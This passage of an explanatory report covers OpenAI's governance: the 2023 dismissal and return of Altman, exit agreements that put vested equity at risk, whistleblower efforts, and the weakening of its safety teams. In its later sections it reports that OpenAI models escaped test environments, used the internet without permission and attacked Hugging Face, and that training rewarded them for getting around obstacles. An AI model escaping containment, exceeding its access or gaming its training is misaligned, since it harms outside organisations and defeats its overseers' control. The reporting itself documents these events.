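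Microsoft was preparing to absorb OpenAI's team and put the cost at roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that buying out the staff's equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares, or $29 billion with them. Sutskever therefore had about $4 billion at stake. He testified that he hadn't been worried about losing it. His denial is weak evidence, because few people would admit to having changed sides for money, but fear for the company he had helped to found is also a plausible motive.

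#### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees strengthened their threat to leave, though they could have left without it. Some were talking about starting a new company, and Murati begged Nadella for a public show of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and xAI. But a start-up would have needed money and computing power, and competitors would have split up the team. Microsoft could take nearly everyone at once, and it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers OpenAI ran on. Without its offer, the directors could have waited to see how many people left.

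Nadella had his own reasons for making the offer. In his deposition, he said the worst result would have been for the team to quit and "go to our competition", though hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". The texts that GeekWire describes contain no threat to cut off OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft hardly needed to make one, because it could either wait for OpenAI to reinstate Altman or hire him and the team itself.

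#### Trust in Altman and fear of collapse

Many employees clearly admired Altman. Hundreds posted hearts online in support of his return, and the first promises to resign came before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. But the number of signatures on the employees' letter doesn't measure how many people admired him, because the signers included Murati, who had complained about him for more than a year, and Sutskever, who had accused him in writing of lying.

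Fear that the company would collapse could lead employees with no strong view of Altman to sign. Even an employee who trusted the board would not want to stay at a company that everyone else was leaving. Each new signature made staying riskier for the rest, much as each withdrawal in a bank run gives other depositors a reason to take out their money. Employees could also sign without committing to leave, because they wrote that they "may choose to resign", as City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reported.

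If staff had neither trusted Altman nor feared a collapse, Microsoft would have had few people to hire. The directors could then have carried on without Altman, Brockman and some senior researchers.

#### No plan for the day after

The directors had not settled on a successor or consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers before the dismissal. OpenAI had three chief executives in three days, and the directors considered a fourth, Amodei. By the time Shear took over, employees had already begun to revolt. A successor who had agreed in advance, knew the evidence and was ready to speak at the staff meeting could have given them a reason to wait.

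The directors would have found it hard to prepare such a plan in secret, because any candidate, investor or executive they approached might have told Altman. But they told Murati on Thursday night. They could have required her support before going ahead, and postponed the vote when she hesitated.

#### How the causes worked together

These explanations depend on one another. The directors needed both reasons that others could check and a trusted insider to vouch for them, because neither was enough alone. They had neither in public, so employees had little cause to trust them over Altman. Microsoft then made it believable that the angry staff would leave together. The tender offer raised the cost of waiting, and after Shear's appointment the staff could see that the directors would not back down on their own.

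The revolt could probably have happened without the tender offer, but it is much harder to imagine if Murati had defended the dismissal or Microsoft had refused to hire the staff.

### Three judgements on the reversal

Fortune (2023) concluded that "the money won". On this view, the directors had legal authority over OpenAI but little practical power, because the company depended on Microsoft. Nadella said at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Zilis took this to mean complete control and called it "terrifying". Nadella testified that he was talking about technology, such as the computing power beneath OpenAI's models and the Microsoft products built on top of them, and wanted to reassure customers that these would survive. His explanation is believable, but it also supports Zilis's worry, because OpenAI would have struggled without Microsoft, which could have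 kept going if OpenAI had collapsed.

The settlement shows that the directors still had some power. Even with nearly the whole staff against them, they kept Altman and Brockman off the new board, kept a seat for D'Angelo and obtained an investigation.

Others think the directors had enough authority and used it badly. Schizer, the governance expert hired by Musk's side, testified that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. Nadella called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Sutskever partly agreed, and told the jury that the directors had received legal advice that "wasn't very good". They had not looked at Altman's and Brockman's personnel files. This view better explains how quickly they lost, since Microsoft's money alone did not force them to surprise their own interim chief executive or leave the staff without a clear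 explanation.

The employees believed they had stopped a bad decision. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her answer follows from a charter that put humanity ahead of the company, but it was unlikely to persuade the people who would lose their jobs. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that OpenAI was not in them.

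Staff were right to object to an unexplained accusation and a rushed process, but they were poorly placed to vouch for Altman because most had seen none of the evidence against him. They could have demanded that evidence before deciding whether he should return. Instead they asked for his reinstatement and the removal of the directors who had accused him. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, testified that she worried the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

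### A power the board could use only once

Directors will tolerate a great deal from a chief executive if dismissing that person may destroy the company. If they expected a dismissal to cost OpenAI half its value, they would tolerate any lapse that seemed likely to do less harm than that, which covers almost everything a chief executive does in a normal week. No sensible board would risk that much over one product launch it hadn't heard about, or one undisclosed interest in a startup fund. So the directors let each incident pass until they saw a pattern, which is harder to prove to outsiders than a single lie.

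The failed attempt also made another one less likely. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats. Their successors knew that employees might revolt again and that Microsoft had been willing to hire them. The threat of dismissal kept some force, because Altman presumably didn't want to repeat the experience, but he had good reason to think that a future board would hesitate.

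Dismissing Altman also put the board in conflict with employees who had done nothing wrong. They stood to lose their jobs, their colleagues and the value of their equity over conduct that most of them had never seen, so they had reason to side with him. A board can take smaller measures without putting employees' jobs at risk, such as requiring notice of every major release, hearing from safety staff without the chief executive in the room, delaying a single model or cutting a bonus. It can also repeat these measures the next month.

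The 2023 board struggled to take even modest steps while Altman was on it. As a director, he had a vote on who would join the board that was supposed to oversee him. The directors had spent months trying to add an AI safety expert. Toner testified that Altman dragged his feet and generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds instead, which helped leave the board deadlocked.

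## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats in November 2023. Employees who had the same doubts about him could still resign and explain why in public, but OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticise it, and told those who hesitated that they could lose equity they had already earned.

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, disclosed these terms on May 17, 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of one of OpenAI's safety teams, had resigned that week. Leike's first public message was only "I resigned", and some people wondered whether the two were protesting against a secret and dangerous project. Piper offered a simpler explanation, that former employees rarely talked about OpenAI because its exit agreement barred them from criticising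 it.

### How the papers worked

OpenAI held its employees' equity through a separate company. That company's founding documents, which Vox obtained a few days later, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose their vested units. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over anything that has already happened, so a new employee who noticed this condition had little reason to worry.

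The release that OpenAI gave departing employees contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and a confidentiality clause that barred signers from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who signed and later broke the agreement could lose their vested equity.

Companies usually offer departing employees extra severance pay to sign exit agreements, but OpenAI offered only the equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

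OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to decide, and most signed. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the equity terms allowed 60. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing could affect the employee's equity and added that "we're just doing things by the book".

One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers that no longer threatened to cancel his equity, but said that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI could do this because the founding documents gave it complete discretion over who took part in a tender offer. They also let it reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero. That clause would matter most to someone dismissed after raising a concern, because even signing the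 release might not protect them.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online forum post, dates OpenAI's lifelong non-disparagement terms to at least 2017 and says that signers took on unlimited personal liability for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the equity provision had been in place since 2019.

### What a researcher with $2 million stood to lose

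Suppose a researcher left OpenAI in early 2024 with vested units worth $2 million.

A departing employee who signed the exit agreement could never criticise OpenAI again, but she kept her vested units and could sell them in a tender offer. In at least two of these sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million each and current employees up to $10 million, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Former employees usually had to wait some months longer, but she could in principle have sold everything in one round. Keeping some units in the hope that their price would rise would have given her another reason to stay quiet.

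If she refused to sign and OpenAI carried out its first threat, she would lose all $2 million. She could then criticise the company, but her confidentiality agreement would still apply. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units, but she couldn't know what it would do in her case, and she had seven days to decide. If she thought there was a one in four chance that OpenAI would cancel her units, her expected loss from refusing was $500,000.

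Under the second threat, she kept her units but could not sell them in any tender offer. She had $2 million on paper but could not use it to buy a house or pay a lawyer. The value of her units also still rose and fell with OpenAI's. Investors valued the company at $86 billion in the sale that ended in early 2024 and at $157 billion that October. If her units had kept pace, they would have been worth about $3.65 million. If OpenAI's value had instead fallen by half, she would have had $1 million and no chance to sell on the way down. OpenAI had no stock market listing in prospect in 2024, so she could not have known how long she would have to wait.

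Another clause let OpenAI buy out a former employee's equity units at any time for their "fair market value". Former employees told CNBC that they had to report each new grant to the tax authorities as having a fair market value of $0, and they asked whether OpenAI could use that figure to take their units for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never required anyone to sell at $0, but its reply did not change the clause.

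### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, faced almost exactly this choice when he quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He left without signing the exit agreement, even though his vested equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

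Kokotajlo discussed the decision on the forum LessWrong after a user, simeon_c, suggested that donors should compensate him. He estimated that the equity would have made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He had refused because he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future, though he wasn't sure yet what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". The terms were so unusual that one commenter assumed he had given up *unvested* equity, and later added a correction.

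Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. He had risked nearly $2 million to be free to give his opinion of the company, but he couldn't disclose the inside information that would have supported it. Because he hadn't signed the exit agreement, however, he could confirm publicly that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise the company.

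Another commenter thought donors would do more good by paying for a lawsuit, since a court might well refuse to let OpenAI take back vested equity for this reason. The threat worked without a court's approval because most employees could not afford to find out whether it was enforceable. Statutes that void some promises of this kind came later.

### What the executives knew

Altman apologised on May 18, the day after Piper's article appeared. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said OpenAI had never used it and never would. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. Kwon told employees that OpenAI's team had noticed the provision about a month earlier, and he took the blame for it not being noticed sooner.

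On May 22, Vox published documents that made both statements harder to believe. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, had signed a termination letter that plainly required the employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. On April 10, 2023, Altman signed the founding documents of the company that held employees' equity, and all three signatures on the last page were his.

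Gizmodo took this to suggest that Altman did know about the threat, but his signature shows only that he approved the documents. Chief executives often sign long contracts that their lawyers wrote and that nobody expects them to read closely. The evidence against Kwon is stronger, because his name was on a letter whose whole purpose was to tell a departing employee about this condition.

When a former employee challenged the cancellation clause, someone at OpenAI decided to threaten him with exclusion from share sales instead, which is even harder to explain as an oversight. Vox could not establish who authorised the new threat. Altman's apology, which said "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", did not cover it, because OpenAI could exclude a person from every sale and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

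At best, Altman had signed documents without knowing that they put at risk what was often the largest part of his employees' pay. The directors who dismissed him in 2023 had complained that they could not rely on what he told them, and six months later many of his staff had the same complaint. One employee who resigned wrote on the company's internal messaging system that his trust in OpenAI's leaders "has been completely broken" by their responses.

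### What OpenAI withdrew

On May 23, OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the release. That evidently covered Kokotajlo, who had expected to lose his. OpenAI also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms or terms against recruiting its staff (CNBC, 2024), and said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

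The only former employees OpenAI did not release from non-disparagement agreements were those whose agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. Mutual agreements probably went mostly to people with enough standing to negotiate, such as senior staff, who also tend to know the most. Outsiders cannot easily count these agreements, because the people bound by them may not be free to mention them.

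The May letter also did not change OpenAI's power over share sales. Later that month, a former employee wrote to the company to ask whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers, and under what circumstances. He had no answer when CNBC reported on the sales in June. OpenAI told CNBC that "all eligible current and former employees" had been able to sell at the same price. But OpenAI decided who was eligible, and former employees also had to comply with all company policies "as determined by OpenAI" to take part.

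OpenAI gave way on most of this later in June, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It set the same sales limit for current and former employees. It promised not to force anyone to sell at fair market value, and to rewrite its equity documents to match. It also let former employees who worked for competitors join the ordinary tender offers. They had previously sold separately because, OpenAI said, it had to give all sellers in a tender offer the same confidential financial information.

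Current employees kept priority if people wanted to sell more equity than investors wanted to buy. Suppose investors offer to buy $1 billion of units, current employees want to sell $900 million and former employees want to sell $400 million. Former employees may then be able to sell only $100 million, a quarter of what they wanted to. This rule makes leaving more costly for all employees, whether or not they criticize the company.

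### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold these companies to account, because governments did not yet oversee them effectively. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, since they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

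1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, and let employees raise these concerns with the public as well as with those three bodies, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
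4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle is worded broadly enough to rule out both cancelling a critic's units and excluding the critic from tender offers.

Eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, signed by name. The other six OpenAI signatories, four of them current employees, signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

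The signatories did not describe any particular incident. Kokotajlo was blunter in an interview with The New York Times, saying OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing to be the first there", a remark quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* But this was also a general judgement, which readers could not easily assess without the facts behind it.

One objection to the letter is that labs have good reasons to keep secrets. A well-meaning employee could publicly describe a training method that a competitor then copies, or a security weakness that a criminal exploits. Employees may also misjudge which details are harmless, because each sees only part of the company's work.

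The signatories accepted much of this. They exempted trade secrets in the third principle and agreed in the fourth that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They held that employees should use a company's anonymous process first once an adequate one existed, but should remain free to go to the public until then.

This is a good answer for non-disparagement agreements. A researcher who says that OpenAI takes too many risks gives nothing useful to a competitor. In the LessWrong discussion with Kokotajlo, one commenter who had signed OpenAI confidentiality agreements about three times defended them as normal, but considered non-disparagement agreements "way more problematic". Another replied that even ordinary confidentiality agreements silence people more than necessary, because signers aren't sure what they may say and so say almost nothing.

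The fourth principle is harder to defend, because the signatories did not settle who decides whether a process has failed. Suppose a researcher warns the board about a model, and the directors study the warning but release the model anyway. The researcher may conclude that the process failed, while the directors think that it worked and the researcher was wrong. A company that accepted the principle would let individual employees publish its confidential information against its wishes. An independent expert body, which the signatories also wanted, could settle some of these disputes, but only if both sides trusted it.

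### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates American financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, then wrote to the agency's chairman on July 1, 2024, to press for an immediate investigation (*Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, 2024). The letter became public on July 13.

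The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. Whistleblower Network News pointed out that the rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. A company can break it by writing a contract that would discourage a report, even if it never enforces the contract.

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements prohibited employees from reporting securities violations to the SEC and made them give up the SEC's rewards for tips that lead to successful cases. OpenAI had already withdrawn most of its non-disparagement terms by then, but Kohn's letter argued that the matter should not end there. In 2015 the SEC had penalised the engineering company KBR over its confidentiality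 agreements, even though KBR had agreed to rewrite them and contact the employees who had signed.

The rule would have helped only some of the people who wanted to speak. A researcher who believed OpenAI had lied to investors about a model's safety could have used it to report that to the SEC. It would not have helped a researcher who believed a model was dangerous but thought OpenAI had described it honestly, or one who wanted to talk to a journalist.

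Senator Chuck Grassley obtained a copy of the letter and wrote to Altman on August 1. He was concerned that the agreements might be stopping employees from making protected disclosures, which are reports that employers cannot legally punish (Grassley, 2024).

The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. It may still have investigated, since it can drop an investigation without telling the public. It was still enforcing the rule on May 22, 2026, when it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

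### OpenAI's equity terms since 2024

OpenAI held its next large tender offer under the looser rules in December 2024. The Japanese investment company SoftBank offered $210 a share to sellers who had held their equity for two years, according to Fortune (2024). SoftBank later bought another $1 billion of employees' shares at a $300 billion valuation, and by August 2025 investors were discussing a further purchase at $500 billion, according to Fortune (2025). In December 2025 OpenAI also ended a restriction on vesting for new employees, which Fortune (2025) linked to competition for AI talent. This helps recruits earn equity but gives them no additional right to sell it after they leave.

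In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. CTech wrote that a new tender offer that year might be a sign that the company was in no rush to go public.

Andrew Ho's case shows that a former employee could by then criticize the labs publicly but still be unable to sell vested equity. Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher, and within a day he publicly called the frontier labs overvalued. He thought their value could plausibly fall by half after they went public, and he advised his former colleagues to sell if they could. Ho held about $700,000 of vested equity and would lose about $350,000 if his prediction came true, but he told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he could not legally sell until OpenAI had gone public and a further waiting period, called a lockup, had ended.

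Ho did not accuse OpenAI of punishing him, and a rule like the two-year holding requirement of 2024 would by itself exclude someone who had stayed only eight months. He could criticise the company's finances under his own name, which the old exit agreement would have forbidden. But he still depended on OpenAI for any chance to sell before the listing. The equal treatment OpenAI promised in 2024 was a company policy, which it could change more easily than the kind of contractual guarantee some reformers now propose.

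## What happened to OpenAI's safety teams and their warnings

Jan Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024 that Vox revealed its exit agreements. Explaining his departure on May 17, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the safety team he led had struggled to get computing power from the company's executives.

Any safety team inside a lab can run into this problem, because the executives whose decisions it questions also set its budget and can close it. How much the team can restrain them depends on what it is allowed to do when they disagree. Some teams can only advise, while stronger ones can delay a test, a training run or a release until someone has dealt with their concern. A team may also have the right to take a dispute to the board.

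### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, in July 2023. Its job was to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. OpenAI said nobody yet knew how, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in the New Yorker in April 2026 that the promised computing power was potentially worth more than a billion dollars (excerpted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*). Leike told them that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool".

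According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023. The team might have expected 20 units a year for four years, or 20 units in total, spread evenly at 5 a year. OpenAI could also have given it 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the 20 in the fourth year. On that last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team after ten months.

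The team received very little computing power, however OpenAI's promise is read. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never came close to 20%. Four people told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on OpenAI's oldest machines, with the worst chips. Even under the 5-unit reading, the team would have received more than twice as much. The comparison is rough because OpenAI promised a share only of the computing power it had by July 2023, and it kept adding computers after that.

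OpenAI allocated computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between allocations. Kahn's sources said executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better chips for work that made money. The company disputes this.

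The team did publish one substantial result, in December 2023, in which it used a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. But the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Unlike most safety teams, Superalignment had a leader on the company's board, Sutskever, who could raise concerns directly at board meetings. He lost his seat after the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems getting computing power then grew worse because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If so, Sutskever could not get the team the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised, even while he was on the board.

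After Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. In a parting message, Leike told staff he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed (Goldman, 2024). Altman and Brockman thanked him and promised more rigorous testing. They planned to shift effort from theories about controlling future models to testing the ones OpenAI was developing.

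### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. She testified at the Musk trial that the team was particularly worried about a few companies controlling a disproportionate share of the world's AI capability, Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI was an obvious candidate to be one of those companies, so its executives were funding research into whether they might become too powerful.

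Campbell said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products while she worked there. At the end of 2024 she learned that the company would dissolve her team. Its members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, so she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did that work.

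Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI's commercial products required enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied, but said its mission did not necessarily require it. Musk's lawyers had called her to help show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and they would have had less use for a researcher who had happily moved to another team. Piedmont Exedra also reports that she dated the end of Superalignment to late 2024, but Kahn's report from May of that year is better evidence of when it ended.

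On September 25, 2024, Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the seven-person team's job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own, more technical description of the job, which was to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

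OpenAI broke up the Mission Alignment team early in 2026, moved its staff to other teams and made Achiam the company's "chief futurist". Altman had himself announced Achiam's appointment to lead the team, which suggests that it had his attention, but that would not have made it independent of him. Neither Mission Alignment nor AGI Readiness is known to have had a direct line to the board or the power to delay a release.

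### Preparedness

The Preparedness team worked much closer to OpenAI's products. It assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, for example by helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and designed ways to contain those risks.

The team's assessments mattered because of a written policy, the Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI had committed to pausing a model's development if the risk reached a level called "Critical" (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026, the company announced that an unreleased model, Astra, presented a Critical cybersecurity risk and that it had paused some training for two weeks. A rule that executives had accepted in advance thus led to a delay at a commercially awkward time.

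But when a power to delay comes from company policy, the company can remove it by changing the policy. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework when it announced the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Executives can also shorten the tests without changing any rule, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2024. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* takes its title from an insider's assessment of the result.

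By the time of the Astra announcement, it was unclear whether the Preparedness team still existed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut it down at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both positions. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the disagreement is mostly about whether to call this arrangement a team.

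Jain's position in the company may matter more. Her predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The head of safety therefore apparently reports to an executive who is also responsible for producing better models. That executive can settle disputes between safety and research quickly, but the chief executive and the board may never hear of them.

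### The overruled warnings of 2026

In the first half of 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during capability tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

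The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) made the exchange public on September 29. Its reporters saw the emails, so the warning is well documented. The claim that OpenAI added no protections afterwards comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a fuller version of the article, also reports outside security researchers saying that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of flaws that exposed staff messages and could expose users' chats.

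The executives read the warning in the employees' emails, weighed it against the release schedule and chose the schedule. The employees had the power to advise and used it properly by writing to people who could have changed the decision.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report. He accepted that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. His reply appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the investigation. Employees also told the newspaper that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made most daily security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved, which means that senior leaders could receive a warning that Altman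 never saw.

Better monitoring might not have prevented the attacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had noticed models using the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alarm on June 27. The staff on call investigated and decided they did not need to stop the test. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The on-call staff evidently had the power to delay at least that test, but they misjudged the danger. Company executives had also recently told two of the on-call staff's colleagues that tests must not fall behind.

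In August, OpenAI said it would make more use of AI models to monitor other models during training and testing. It said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but the two employees had wanted closer monitoring of tests. Alabama's attorney general had meanwhile subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. Those records could show who overruled the warning and whether anyone told the directors.

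### Access to the board

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had taken security concerns to senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The five described a code repository in which employees could see technical details of projects they did not work on, and said that nobody regularly reviewed the security of the environments in which OpenAI tested its models. Reuters published its report on November 3, 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) summarises it.

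OpenAI told Reuters that it restricted access to sensitive work, that the main repository did not contain all its code or models, and that its internal tools now receive regular reviews. The current reviews don't contradict the complaint, which concerned earlier years. The five were recalling events from about four years earlier, and they spoke after the 2026 breach had made test environments an obvious target for criticism. But if they are right, directors heard about a weakness in the same part of the company that failed in 2026.

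Those directors knew about some security problems but, according to Helen Toner, learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Because nobody had told them about the launch beforehand, they could not easily connect it with a security concern.

Warnings could also reach the board by luck. After a board meeting, an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model without the required safety review. According to the New Yorker article, Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. The employee had no formal right to report to the board and happened to meet a director who would listen.

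The four teams had these powers, as far as OpenAI's statements and press reports show:

| Team | Advise | Delay | Take a matter to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Yes | None known | Through Sutskever, until November 2023 |
| AGI Readiness, to late 2024 | Yes | None known | None known |
| Mission Alignment, 2024–26 | Yes | None known | None known |
| Preparedness, status disputed since July 2026 | Yes | Indirectly, through the "Critical" threshold | No known right of its own |

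### The case for spreading safety work across teams

OpenAI's leaders say separate safety teams are a poor way to make models safe. CTech reported that Brockman defended the 2026 reorganisation as creating "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Holmes had taken the idea seriously two years earlier in a column for The Information, *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*.

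Superalignment is a reason to think they may be right, because it was a separate, prominent team that was short of resources. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model can see problems early and use the same computers. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach found that during one training run the company had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in ways it did not intend. A researcher inside the training team would have had a better chance of noticing this than one who received the finished model.

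The same investigation also supports keeping a central team. One group of employees saw models reaching the internet, and other employees handled the alarm a month later. Someone with overall responsibility might have connected the two. Constantin objects that no single team has that responsibility under the new arrangement. Specialists in separate teams may also find it harder to object together, and their managers may have release dates to meet.

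The record of OpenAI's earlier reorganisations is discouraging. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman. People leave for many reasons, including better offers, but Campbell's reason was that her kind of work no longer had a place, which would be surprising if OpenAI had merely moved it elsewhere.

OpenAI could settle much of this argument with figures it already has. It could publish how much computing power and how many people were devoted to safety across the company before and after each reorganisation. If the totals held steady or rose, the charge that reorganisation quietly cuts safety work would be much weaker. It could also publish how often safety staff asked for a delay, how often they got one, and what happened when executives refused. With integration, warnings like those of 2026 should lead to changes sooner,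 and executives should overrule fewer of them. A fall in the number of warnings would prove little by itself, because it could mean either that models were safer or that employees were more cautious about speaking up.

Employees may well have become more cautious about raising safety concerns. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff could raise such concerns and disagree openly until the company dismissed the three of them in October 2026. OpenAI defended the dismissals by alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

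## OpenAI's oversight after 2023

The two employees who warned about weak monitoring in 2026 wrote to executives, who overruled them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, had the power to overrule those executives. OpenAI set it up in 2024, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware made its powers a condition of letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025.

### The October 2025 restructuring

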